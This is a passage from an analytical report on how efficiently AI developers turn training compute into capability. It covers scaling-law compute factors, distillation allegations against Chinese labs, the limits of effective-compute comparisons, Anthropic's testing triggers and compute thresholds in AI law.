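Both the slope θ and the starting level ν can differ between families. To compare families, Ruan and colleagues estimated how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match a given model's capability. Dividing that number by the model's actual training compute gives its compute factor relative to Llama 2. They could estimate the Llama 2 equivalent for GPT-4 but not its compute factor, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute.

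If slopes differ between developers, no single compute factor describes a developer's efficiency at every scale. Suppose two families are equally capable at 10^23 FLOP, but one gains 0.8 points of capability for each tenfold increase in compute and the other gains 1.0. At 10^25 FLOP the steeper family has gained 2 points, and the flatter one would need 10^25.5 FLOP, or 3.2 times as much compute, to match it. At 10^21 FLOP the flatter family has the advantage, by the same factor. Mertens and colleagues assume one slope for all developers, so their factors could not show such a reversal.

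Ruan and colleagues used the method to forecast accurately, from weaker models alone, how stronger models would do on tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly. Their forecasts, which they fixed in advance, also fitted later releases such as Llama 3.1 405B. Forecasts from training FLOP alone were much less accurate, probably because the same amount of compute produces different levels of capability in different model families.

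Some of that difference comes from choices that researchers can identify. Liu (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, predicted benchmark scores 3 to 28 per cent better by using features of a model's design and data as well as its size and token count. One such feature was the share of code in the training data, and a share of 15 to 25 per cent gave a good balance between language and programming tasks.

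### Later studies

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, extended the approach to about 7,000 models released up to March 2026. They estimated the score that only 2 per cent of models exceed at a given amount of pre-training compute. At 10^24 FLOP, their estimate is 56 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 54 per cent on MATH Level 5.

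On MMLU-Pro, the limit barely moved between the first half of 2024 and March 2025, while on mathematics it kept rising. Mertens and colleagues found 7.5-fold shared progress on MMLU-Pro, but their estimates also show no gain after mid-2024. Both studies rely mainly on the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Scores on MMLU-Pro also depend more on scale than scores on some other tests. In Zhang and colleagues' latest data, the limit for a 13-billion-parameter model is 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro but 94 per cent on MATH Level 5. Studies that use MMLU-Pro will therefore tend to find that compute matters more, and efficient training less, than studies that use mathematics tests.

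Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate curve to the scores of closed models with known compute on GPQA science questions, and found that the same S-shape worked. Neither their main model nor the regression by Mertens and colleagues has a term for whether a model is open or closed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compares open and closed models on GPQA by the price of running them. Open models offered the best value at low and medium cost, and closed models had the lowest error rates, but these prices are a poor measure of training FLOP.

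Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because their data do not cover the compute these models use while answering. Adding them back hardly changed the share of variation each factor explains, but scale then accounted for less of the progress at the frontier. Training compute alone would be a misleading input for newer models. In Du and colleagues' tests, Kimi K2.6 used about 13 times as many tokens per problem as GPT-5.4 at medium effort and still solved fewer problems.

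## Whether open developers can be more efficient than closed ones

An open developer can keep an efficiency advantage only if its methods help it more than they help its closed rivals. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an April 2026 essay from Epoch AI, centers on this condition as it applies to "compute-poor" developers, which have around a tenth of the compute of the leading companies. Suppose a new optimizer halves the compute needed for a given capability. A tenfold disadvantage shrinks to fivefold while only the poorer developer uses the optimizer, then returns to tenfold once both use it.

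Openness makes such an advantage harder to keep. DeepSeek and Moonshot describe their methods in technical reports, and anyone who downloads a model can inspect its architecture. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gives an example of how quickly published ideas spread. Gated delta networks, a form of linear attention, appeared in late 2024. By mid-2026 Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention, Alibaba's latest Qwen models and the American Olmo Hybrid all used related designs. Closed developers can use the same idea without telling anyone. Their own methods also spread, but more slowly, as staff change jobs and rivals work out how products were made.

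Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with little compute could gain an advantage: inventing better methods, copying leading developers' methods, and training on their models' outputs.

### Inventing better methods

A shortage of compute may push developers towards methods that save it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, quotes the analyst Brendan Burke, who thinks the shortage led Chinese laboratories to attention methods that need about a tenth of the calculations. But such methods save most on long texts, and developers do most of their pre-training on short ones. More generally, Epoch AI suggests that compute-rich developers may stick to training methods they trust, because a risky idea that fails in a large training run wastes more money than one that fails in a small run.

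But developers need compute to find out which ideas work. Barnett (2025) estimated how much in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* by listing 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and adding up the compute for the experiments in each original paper. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or on no more than eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no operations, mostly because they do the same calculation more efficiently.

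DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for V3, including latent attention and its mixture-of-experts design. He estimates that the published experiments for all five took about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 16 per cent of V3's pre-training compute. The cluster that trained V3 could have run them in about nine days. The other 12 innovations came from outside the company, and Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work, so five may overstate DeepSeek's share.

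Published experiments account for only a small part of research spending, because papers seldom report failed ideas. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) has better evidence for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the other figures.

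| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share on final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |

OpenAI spent 15 to 18 times as much as either Chinese company on final runs, but 24 to 42 times as much on everything else, which includes experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These ratios are in dollars, and the ratios in FLOP may differ because experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do. Still, a comparison of final runs alone probably understates how much more OpenAI can explore. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, and Moonshot's researchers were shocked when Lambert joked that an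 average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100s.

Inventing new methods also takes more and more compute. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, Barnett found that the requirement grew 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median such innovation will need 10^24 FLOP in 2028, nearly a third of the compute used to pre-train V3. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This suggests that developers with little compute can invent useful methods, but not that they will invent more than their rivals. Epoch AI thinks the rivals are more likely to invent more, since OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and the richest laboratories can pay researchers the most.

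### Copying the leaders' methods

Reasoning models show how quickly a closed method can spread. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, and several other developers followed within months, some using several times less training compute than OpenAI. Epoch AI's essay mentions hearsay that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If this is true, a developer with abundant compute copied the method faster than DeepSeek did, although Anthropic released its first reasoning model a month after R1.

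A case from biology suggests that copies can be less accurate than the original. Academics released RoseTTAFold, a system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 and before DeepMind had published the details of its system. By Epoch AI's estimates, RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2, but it scored 80 per cent on a standard test of accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for AlphaFold 2.

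Copying saves more on research than on training. A follower that knows which of ten ideas works has to test only that one, but its final training run takes as many FLOP as the leader's would with the same recipe. A perfect copy therefore gives a compute factor of 1 relative to the leader. To do better, the follower has to improve on the recipe. It also starts late, and the leader can keep improving while the follower trains its model.

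If copying were replacing research, followers would spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, as this predicts, but Z.ai's is only slightly higher than OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12 per cent without its video models. Denain and Wu regard that figure as a lower bound, because they could not remove the research behind those models from the total. They draw no firm conclusion, because they have data on only three companies and the margins of error are wide.

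### Training on the leaders' outputs

Of the three routes, only distillation clearly favours followers. A company at the frontier can distil its own large models into small ones, but it has no stronger outside model to learn from.

The best-documented example is DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The distillation used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The table gives percentage scores on AIME (competition mathematics), MATH (easier mathematics problems) and GPQA (science questions). The training figures for the Qwen models were calculated for this report, assuming Alibaba trained every size on as many tokens as the 72-billion-parameter version.

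| Model | Active parameters | Training FLOP | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January version) | 37 billion | 3.5 × 10^24 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 1.5 × 10^24 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 7.6 × 10^23 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

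Almost all of this compute went into Alibaba's pre-training. Distilling R1 into the 32-billion-parameter model added less than a thousandth to that. Including pre-training, that model took as much compute as R1 but scored lower on all three tests. The 7-billion-parameter model took about a fifth as much compute as R1 and came within 5 points of it on MATH, but was 22 points behind on GPQA.

Epoch AI also estimated that without distillation, Qwen2.5 would have needed several times as much pre-training compute to match its performance on GPQA, and more than a hundred times as much on MATH. These estimates differ so much that a single benchmark is a poor guide to the overall gain. Broader evidence suggests a smaller reduction. Olmo 3, an open model from the American institute Ai2, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, and therefore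 with about a sixth of the FLOP. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training recipe, so Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper limit on distillation's contribution.

Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. Distilled models also tend to be weaker outside the skills they were trained on. Developers still have to run large-scale reinforcement learning to get good reasoning across many kinds of tasks, and the leaders can keep their best models private. None of the evidence measures the gain from distillation for a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K3.

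### What the distillation allegations change

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, FBI and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency claimed that distillation accounts for much of what Chinese developers have achieved. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. CyberScoop quotes their joint advisory as calling such campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, the agencies believe the campaigns narrowed the performance gap and cut the companies' research and compute costs.

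China denies the US accusation of distillation. A foreign ministry spokesperson quoted in AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance". China's commerce ministry had rejected an earlier accusation against Moonshot and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

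SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies also called the $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3 "misleading" because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. It notes that the agencies provide no independent accounting of that cost. DeepSeek allegedly targeted models including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4, GPT-5 and several versions of GPT-4. Of these, only versions of GPT-4 were available when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The allegation therefore bears more on DeepSeek's later models than on V3, the model that made the company known for efficiency.

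Counting this data would add little to a developer's spending or training compute. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. At 10,000 tokens each, Lambert's rough figure for such exchanges, that is 34 billion tokens. Even at $50 per million output tokens, which Fortune (2026) gives as the price of Anthropic's Fable, they would cost $1.7 million. If a model with a trillion active parameters generated them, it would use 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the estimated training compute of Kimi K3. Moonshot may have obtained much more than Anthropic detected, but ten times as much data would still cost only $17 million and take less than 10 per cent of K3's estimated training compute to generate.

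The larger saving is the extra compute a developer would have needed to reach the same capability without a teacher model. No one has published an estimate of this saving for any of the accused companies. Just Security argues that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", which is a fair objection to compute factors based on benchmark scores. If distillation from American models saved DeepSeek half the compute it would otherwise have needed for R1, the date-adjusted factor of 4.7 against o1 would fall to about 2.4, and distillation would not explain the remaining difference.

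### How much of its deficit Moonshot made up

Kimi K3 revived the argument in July 2026 because it came closer to the best closed models than any open model since R1. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3. Some of the public evidence comes from K3's own answers. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. This suggests distillation, but Denain and Wu point out, in discussing Z.ai's GLM-5, that a model can pick up this habit from AI-written text on the web. Researchers quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) objected that the US claims lacked evidence.

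Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, about five weeks before Moonshot released K3. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable's outputs late in K3's post-training, but could hardly have used them for most of its pre-training. This time limit does not apply to the many older Claude, GPT and Gemini models that the agencies also accuse Moonshot of distilling.

Moonshot's head of business, Huang Zhenxin, denied that K3 came from distillation and attributed its performance to the company's optimizer, linear attention and attention residuals. 聯合新聞網's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術* reports his claim that the optimizer makes 20 trillion training tokens as effective as 40 trillion, halving the cost. Independent tests of Muon, the optimizer Moonshot used for K2, found much smaller savings, so his figure needs outside confirmation.

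Others think K3 is too good for distillation to be the whole explanation. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind, who finds the results "impossible to explain through distillation alone". Lambert thinks distillation from American models made at most a relatively small contribution.

Moonshot's claim that K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as K2 gives some support to this view, because it concerns only pre-training, where distilled data would be a small share of the total. If Moonshot used at least as many pre-training tokens as for K2, 34 billion distilled tokens would be at most about 0.2 per cent of them. Distilled data matters much more in post-training, where 4 billion tokens were enough to change Qwen2.5 considerably. Moonshot could therefore have made real gains in pre-training and also raised K3's benchmark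 scores by distilling Claude.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, believes that a talented small team and strong research on reinforcement learning, architecture and data helped Moonshot make up for a lot of its "compute deficit". Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argues that "a small lab with taste" can reduce the compute needed for a frontier model. A week before Moonshot released K3, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier".

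These views conflict with Epoch AI's less than they seem to. K3 still trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and a developer needs a smaller efficiency advantage to trail the leader than to match it. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls sixfold a year, matching a model four months after its release takes 1.8 times less compute than matching it at release. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute therefore needs a tenfold advantage to match the leader, but only about a 5.5-fold one to stay four months behind. Distillation, which Epoch AI guesses narrows the gap severalfold, could provide that advantage when combined with some real improvement in methods.

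Moonshot also made up part of its deficit with more compute, training K3 with an estimated three to seven times as much as K2. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune, and Patel notes that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. The White House alleges that Moonshot bought servers with restricted Nvidia GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. Lambert adds that Chinese developers have had fewer customers to serve, so they can devote a larger share of their chips to training. Extra compute doesn't raise capability per training FLOP, but someone who knows only that Moonshot is small could easily mistake its effects for efficiency.

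### Open, Chinese or short of compute

Most of the efficient open models come from Chinese companies with limited compute, so comparing open models with closed ones usually also means comparing countries and budgets. The exceptions suggest that openness itself has little to do with efficiency.

Meta, an American company with plenty of compute, released Llama 3.1 405B openly. The model took 11.5 times as many training FLOP as DeepSeek-V3 and scored slightly lower, so publishing weights does not guarantee efficiency. Microsoft and Nvidia also publish weights, and their estimated efficiency is among the highest of any developer, mostly for small models, so large American companies can be efficient. Ai2, an American institute, has far less compute than the leading companies, and the saving in tokens with its Olmo 3 suggests that developers outside China with little compute can be efficient too.

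OpenAI's gpt-oss is the most direct example of why releasing a model's weights doesn't change its capability per training FLOP. OpenAI, which keeps GPT-5 closed, released the weights of gpt-oss after training, when the model's compute and capability were already fixed. But the decision to release them may have affected the model's design. Anyone can inspect gpt-oss, so OpenAI had a reason to leave out architectural ideas it wanted to keep secret. An open model from a closed developer may therefore be less efficient than the developer could make it.

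Closed Chinese models help separate the effect of openness from the effect of country. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Epoch AI guesses that Doubao Pro, like Grok 4, is inefficient for its size. For a long time, Alibaba offered its largest models only through its cloud service and released smaller ones openly. Its closed Qwen 3.7 Max placed below the open models from Moonshot and Z.ai in Lambert's July 2026 ranking. The ranking doesn't show which company was more efficient, because Alibaba has not published the model's training compute.

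Companies also change their release policies. Baidu began releasing weights with ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's example, while Meta has moved away from open releases. A Meta model that would have counted as open in 2024 would now count as closed, even if the same engineers trained it in the same way.

Limited compute may even be why some developers release their weights. The Decoder reports that Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, attributes China's open releases partly to a shortage of chips for serving customers. Lambert thinks Chinese developers first released weights because they needed users, attention and feedback. If they are right, limited compute encourages companies both to release weights and to train efficiently, so open models will look more efficient on average even if openness does nothing for efficiency. Separating the effect of openness from that of limited compute would require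 training figures for developers that have little compute and keep their models closed, and these companies have the least reason to publish them.

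## What unequal efficiency does to effective-compute comparisons

Effective compute expresses the size of a training run and the efficiency of the developer's methods as a single number. It is training compute multiplied by a compute factor relative to a stated reference method:

effective compute = training FLOP × compute factor

Suppose a closed developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP using the reference method, and an open developer trains one with 10^25 FLOP using methods that are ten times as efficient. Both models have an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP and should be equally capable.

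Hernandez and Brown defined effective compute in 2020, in the paper that gave the factor of 44 for AlexNet. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the estimate that methods improve about threefold a year, applied the idea to language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises the 2024 paper's result as methods becoming 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, while physical compute grew about ten-million-fold. Together, these increased effective compute by a factor of about 2 × 10^11.

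### When the factor comes from the scores

Effective compute can explain why two models are equally capable only if the compute factor comes from independent evidence. In comparisons of open and closed models it usually doesn't. Someone notices that two models have similar scores, divides one FLOP total by the other, and calls the ratio the open developer's efficiency. In the example above, the open model's effective compute would then be:

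10^25 × (10^26 / 10^25) = 10^26

The open model's own FLOP cancel out, so its effective compute is only another way of expressing that the models score equally. If its developer turned out to have used only 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the factor would rise from 10 to 50 and the effective compute would still be 10^26.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* contains a factor of this kind. It divides the 30.84 million GPU-hours Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B by the 2.788 million used for DeepSeek-V3, which performed at least as well, and uses the result, 11, as the top of its range for how much compute a mixture-of-experts design saves. It acknowledges that the two models also differ in their chips and other methods. Using the 11 to explain why V3 matches Llama would be circular. The bottom of the range, 7, doesn't depend on V3's scores because it comes from a comparison of mixture-of-experts and dense models with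 matched FLOP. Even 7 may be high, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reviews several comparisons and puts the saving at no more than a factor of about 2.

A factor estimated from one pair of models is informative if it correctly predicts the scores of later models from their training FLOP. This requires the factor to stay the same when the budget, benchmark or reference method changes, and often it doesn't.

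### The factor changes with scale

The table compares two hypothetical methods. The part of the loss that training can remove scales as compute^(−0.05) with the old method and compute^(−0.06) with the new one. Losses are relative to the loss at 10^19 FLOP, where the methods are equally good.

| FLOP | Loss, old method | Loss, new method | FLOP the new method needs to match the old | Compute factor |
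|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.41 | 1.51 | 3.2 × 10^16 | 0.32 |
| 10^19 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10^19 | 1 |
| 10^22 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 3.2 × 10^21 | 3.2 |
| 10^25 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 10^24 | 10 |

The factor is (C / 10^19)^(1/6), where C is the old method's compute and 1/6 comes from 1 − 0.05/0.06. A developer who tested the new method at 10^16 FLOP would have rejected it. One who measured a factor of 3.2 at 10^22 FLOP and applied it to a run of 10^24 FLOP would estimate its effective compute at 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the true figure.

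The new method also gives larger gains to developers with more compute. A run of 10^25 FLOP with it matches 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP with the old one. Two developers who both use the new method, one with 10^24 FLOP and one with 10^25, are therefore sixteenfold apart in effective compute but tenfold apart in actual compute. An outsider could easily mistake the extra gap for better methods at the larger developer.

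*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found curves like these by comparing the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The study trained both on the same data at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extending the curves to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a single factor of about 7 from published results.

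The gap grew within the experiments, which is good evidence that the factor depends on scale, but the factor's size at modern budgets is very uncertain. The largest runs used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The study extrapolates from these to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for 2023, and estimates that all the improvements since the LSTM together give a factor of 3,360. Making the difference between the two slopes 25 per cent smaller or larger changes that factor to 485 or 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such scale dependence as weak evidence against projecting future algorithmic progress from past rates.

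Dividing the compute budget better between parameters and data can have a similar effect without any change in architecture. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into larger models, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow together. The table applies the formulas in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which assume that Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law is correct.

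| Budget | Model and data under the older rule | Model and data under the newer rule | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 5 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens | 3.4 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.4 trillion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 117 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 46 |

It is unclear which developers ever followed the older rule, so the table doesn't say how much any company gained by changing.

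The gains from smaller improvements seem to depend less on scale. Reverting four newer components of the transformer in the study, including its activation function and position encoding, barely changed the slope and raised the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33. Multiplying the four separately measured gains would have predicted a factor of 3.55. Open and closed developers probably all train some form of transformer, so the compute factor between their models may vary less with scale than the factor between transformers and LSTMs. Newer ways of increasing the number of experts could be an exception, but the study did not test them.

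*Rethinking LLM Advancement* tested individual methods on two small models. It counted the training steps each method needed to reach the baseline's final loss, or an easier target if the method never reached that loss.

| Method | Factor at 50 million parameters | Factor at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (all heads share keys and values) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
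| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The previous two plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The study classes the two attention methods as "compute-dependent" and the rest as "compute-independent". But one factor in the second group falls from 3.5 to 1.8 when the model roughly doubles in size, so it is hardly independent of scale. The attention results are also doubtful. Both methods reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, which means a factor of at least 1 by the study's own definition. I'd treat the results for both groups as weak evidence, because both models trained for only 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of what the larger one needs to converge.

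### The factor changes with the benchmark

Some training methods improve one skill far more than another. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1 into Qwen2.5 was equivalent to multiplying training compute by a factor of several on GPQA science questions, but by more than 100 on MATH. The 32-billion-parameter version was trained with 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so a factor of 100 gives it an effective compute of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP on math, close to the estimated training compute of GPT-4.5. If "several" means five, its effective compute on science questions would be 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than GPT-4's training compute.

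A broad index averages over such differences, but the result still depends on which tests it includes. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, than their overall capability predicts, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tend to show the reverse. Adding more image tests to the index would raise Google's apparent efficiency relative to Anthropic's, even if neither company's models changed.

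### The factor changes with the reference

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives an extreme example of how the choice of reference method affects measured efficiency gains. It considers a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their compute factor stays at 2 when measured against a dense transformer, which means no efficiency improvement, but grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, because the LSTM's disadvantage increases with the compute budget.

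If an open and a closed model are equally capable, the choice of reference method doesn't affect the comparison, because any method would need the same compute to match either one. The choice matters when one model is more capable. In the earlier example, the effective compute of the 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP runs differs by a factor of 16 with the old method as the reference, but by a factor of 10 with the new one. A claim that one company has ten times the effective compute of another is therefore incomplete without the reference method.

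### Turning ECI points into FLOP

To convert a gap in capability into a ratio of compute, Ho and colleagues assume that capability rises in a straight line with the natural logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

The slope k measures how much a model gains from more compute, and b represents the quality of the methods. If two models have the same b, the ratio of their compute is e^(gap/k), where gap is the difference in their capability. For the three Llama generations, k was 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, averaging 0.168.

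These slopes apply to the paper's scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They score 126 and 150 on the published ECI, so one unit on the paper's scale is about 23 ECI points. The table shows the resulting compute ratios.

| ECI gap | k = 0.20 (LLaMA 2) | k = 0.168 (average) | k = 0.12 (LLaMA 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 points | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 8 points | 5.7 | 7.9 | 18 |
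| 10 points | 8.8 | 13 | 37 |

These ratios can be used to compare models with different scores. Qwen3-235B used about a fourteenth of the compute guessed for GPT-5 and scored 4.2 points lower. That gap corresponds to a factor of 3.0 in compute, so Qwen3's remaining efficiency advantage is a factor of about 4.6, or between 3.0 and 5.5 depending on k.

The same conversion makes open developers in 2026 look less efficient than their average lag of four months suggested. Their best models score an average of 8 ECI points below the best closed models on the same date, which corresponds to about an eighth of the effective compute. A developer that reached this level with a tenth of the leaders' FLOP would be only about 1.3 times as efficient as the leaders, with a range of 0.6 to 1.8. The four-month lag implied a factor of about 5.5, if methods improve sixfold a year. Part of the disagreement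 may come from the lenient test behind the four-month figure.

The conversion rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues had too little data to check whether the slope changes with scale. The Qwen2.5 family has a slope of 0.15, which makes a 10-point gap equivalent to a factor of 18 in compute. Fitting all models with known compute gives a slope of 0.22 and a factor of 7, but this fit is biased because newer models have both more compute and better methods. The rate of 23 ECI points per unit is also approximate, since o1 and GPT-5 give about 19.

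Errors in the scores matter just as much. An error of 4.5 ECI points, half the width of a typical uncertainty interval, changes the compute ratio by a factor of 3.2 at the average slope. Ho and colleagues also checked whether models do better on benchmarks that developers publicise. They found a difference of 0.12 units, equivalent to a factor of 2 in compute, but it was not statistically significant. If only one developer gained this much, its efficiency would look twice as high as it was, though an equal gain for all developers would cancel out in a comparison.

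### Effective compute in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic has used effective compute to decide when to test its models for dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the rule in the October 2024 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic would routinely check whether six months had passed, or effective compute had grown more than fourfold, since the last comprehensive assessment. If either had happened, it would carry out a new one. The post objects to the word "routinely" and argues that Anthropic should commit to an assessment at least every six months.

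Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* before its 2026 rewrite, effective compute affected only when a model was tested. The decision to deploy the model depended on how close its capabilities were to set thresholds and on the safeguards in place. An error in the compute factor could therefore delay a test but would not change the standard the model had to meet.

At typical rates of progress, the two triggers come at about the same time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year. If methods also improve sixfold a year, effective compute quadruples in about five months. If methods improve threefold a year, it quadruples in six to seven months.

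Individual models can differ greatly from such averages. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet with only 1.2 times as many FLOP as the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released eight months earlier, but the newer model scores 12 ECI points higher. That gap converts to a 22-fold rise in effective compute, with a range of 14-fold to 77-fold depending on k. The change would therefore have fallen short of a fourfold trigger in physical FLOP but exceeded a fourfold trigger in effective compute anywhere in that range. Some of the higher score comes from longer reasoning when the model answers, which neither measure counts.

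For smaller changes, an outsider couldn't tell whether the trigger had been reached, because a fourfold rise corresponds to about 5 ECI points, which is less than the width of a single score's uncertainty interval. Anthropic could measure the rise more precisely with its own training experiments, but it would still have to choose a reference method. If the old method is the reference, a 3.2-fold increase in physical compute with the new method in the earlier example is a fourfold increase in effective compute.

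Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective in February, is organised around a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. Version 3.4, effective in July, keeps that structure and has separate sections on the scope and timing of the Risk Reports and on external review.

### Training both recipes at matched budgets

Someone could measure a compute factor without circularity by training both developers' recipes at several budgets:

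1. Fix both recipes, including the data, and choose the benchmarks in advance.
2. Train each recipe with 10^20, 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, putting equal effort into tuning both.
3. At each level of capability, divide the FLOP one recipe needs by the FLOP the other needs, and see whether the ratio changes with scale.
4. Use the result to predict both recipes' scores at a larger budget before training there.

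*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* did much of this on a tiny scale. It tested eight learning rates at each of 11 model sizes for each architecture, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. According to the study, more extensive tuning could still improve the LSTM's results, so even this much tuning may not make a comparison fair.

Many laboratories could afford the larger version. Its eight runs would use 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP in total, about 7 per cent of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. At V3's average training speed, they would take about 180,000 H800 hours, or $360,000 at $2 an hour, plus the cost of tuning.

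The recipes are harder to get because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their architectures but not their full training data, and data can matter a good deal. One study cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, but claimed a tenfold gain for its own new dataset. A closed developer could train DeepSeek's architecture and its own on the same data to measure how much of the difference comes from architecture. Outsiders can't run even that test unless the closed developer shares its design.

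## Training compute as a stand-in for capability in law and policy

Laws that single out powerful AI models set thresholds for training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and don't adjust for how efficiently the developer used it. An efficient developer can therefore stay below a threshold with a model as capable as others above it. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in California's and New York's laws.

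### What each law counts

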